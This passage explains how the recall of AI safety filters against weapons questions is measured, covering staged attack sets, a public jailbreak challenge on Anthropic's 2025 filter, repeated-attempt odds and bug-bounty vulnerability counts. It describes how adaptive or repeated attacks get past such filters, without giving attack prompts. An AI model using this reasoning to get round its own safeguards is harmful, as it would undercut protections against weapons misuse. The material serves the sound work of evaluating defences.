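Like the cap on false accusations, the guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the sampled ones. Jawad and colleagues warn that it can fail if the mix of attacks changes, and that it does not cover attackers who adapt to the filter.

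Both problems are severe for weapons filters. To show with 95% confidence that a filter's recall is at least 95%, an operator would need 59 real dangerous exchanges, and the filter would have to catch them all. At a rate of ten per 10 million, finding 59 would take about 59 million exchanges. Someone would also have to identify every dangerous exchange among them, including those the filter passed. The wave service could estimate its misses by checking random images, because one in twenty contained a wave. A reviewer checking random chatbot exchanges would have to read about a million to find a dangerous one.

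Operators therefore measure recall on staged attacks. The 2025 filter blocked over 95% of a large set of artificial attacks, compared with 14% for Claude without the filter. Anthropic then invited the public to try to beat it for a week in February 2025. Of the 339 people who got an answer to at least one of eight forbidden questions, four got answers to all eight, one of them using a single method throughout. The 95% was an average over a fixed set of attacks, and the filter's recall is close to zero against someone who has found a method that works.

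Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. Harmless users have no reason to search for the filter's mistakes, so last month's false-positive rate is usually a fair guide to this month's, but last month's recall may not be.

Cunningham and colleagues report how many serious vulnerabilities human testers found in the 2026 filter, but not its recall against them. A serious vulnerability is a method that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give. Paid testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the 2025 design and one in 198,000 on the 2026 design. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The improvement is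 therefore likely but not certain, even before allowing for changes in the testers' questions and rewards.

The results also depend on who is testing. For the first two-stage design, nobody in the paid programme found a method that answered all eight questions in that much detail, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also record how long each vulnerability took to find, which was 30 hours for the only one found in the 2026 design. These times give a rough idea of the effort an attack takes, but they can't be converted into the share of attacks a filter catches.
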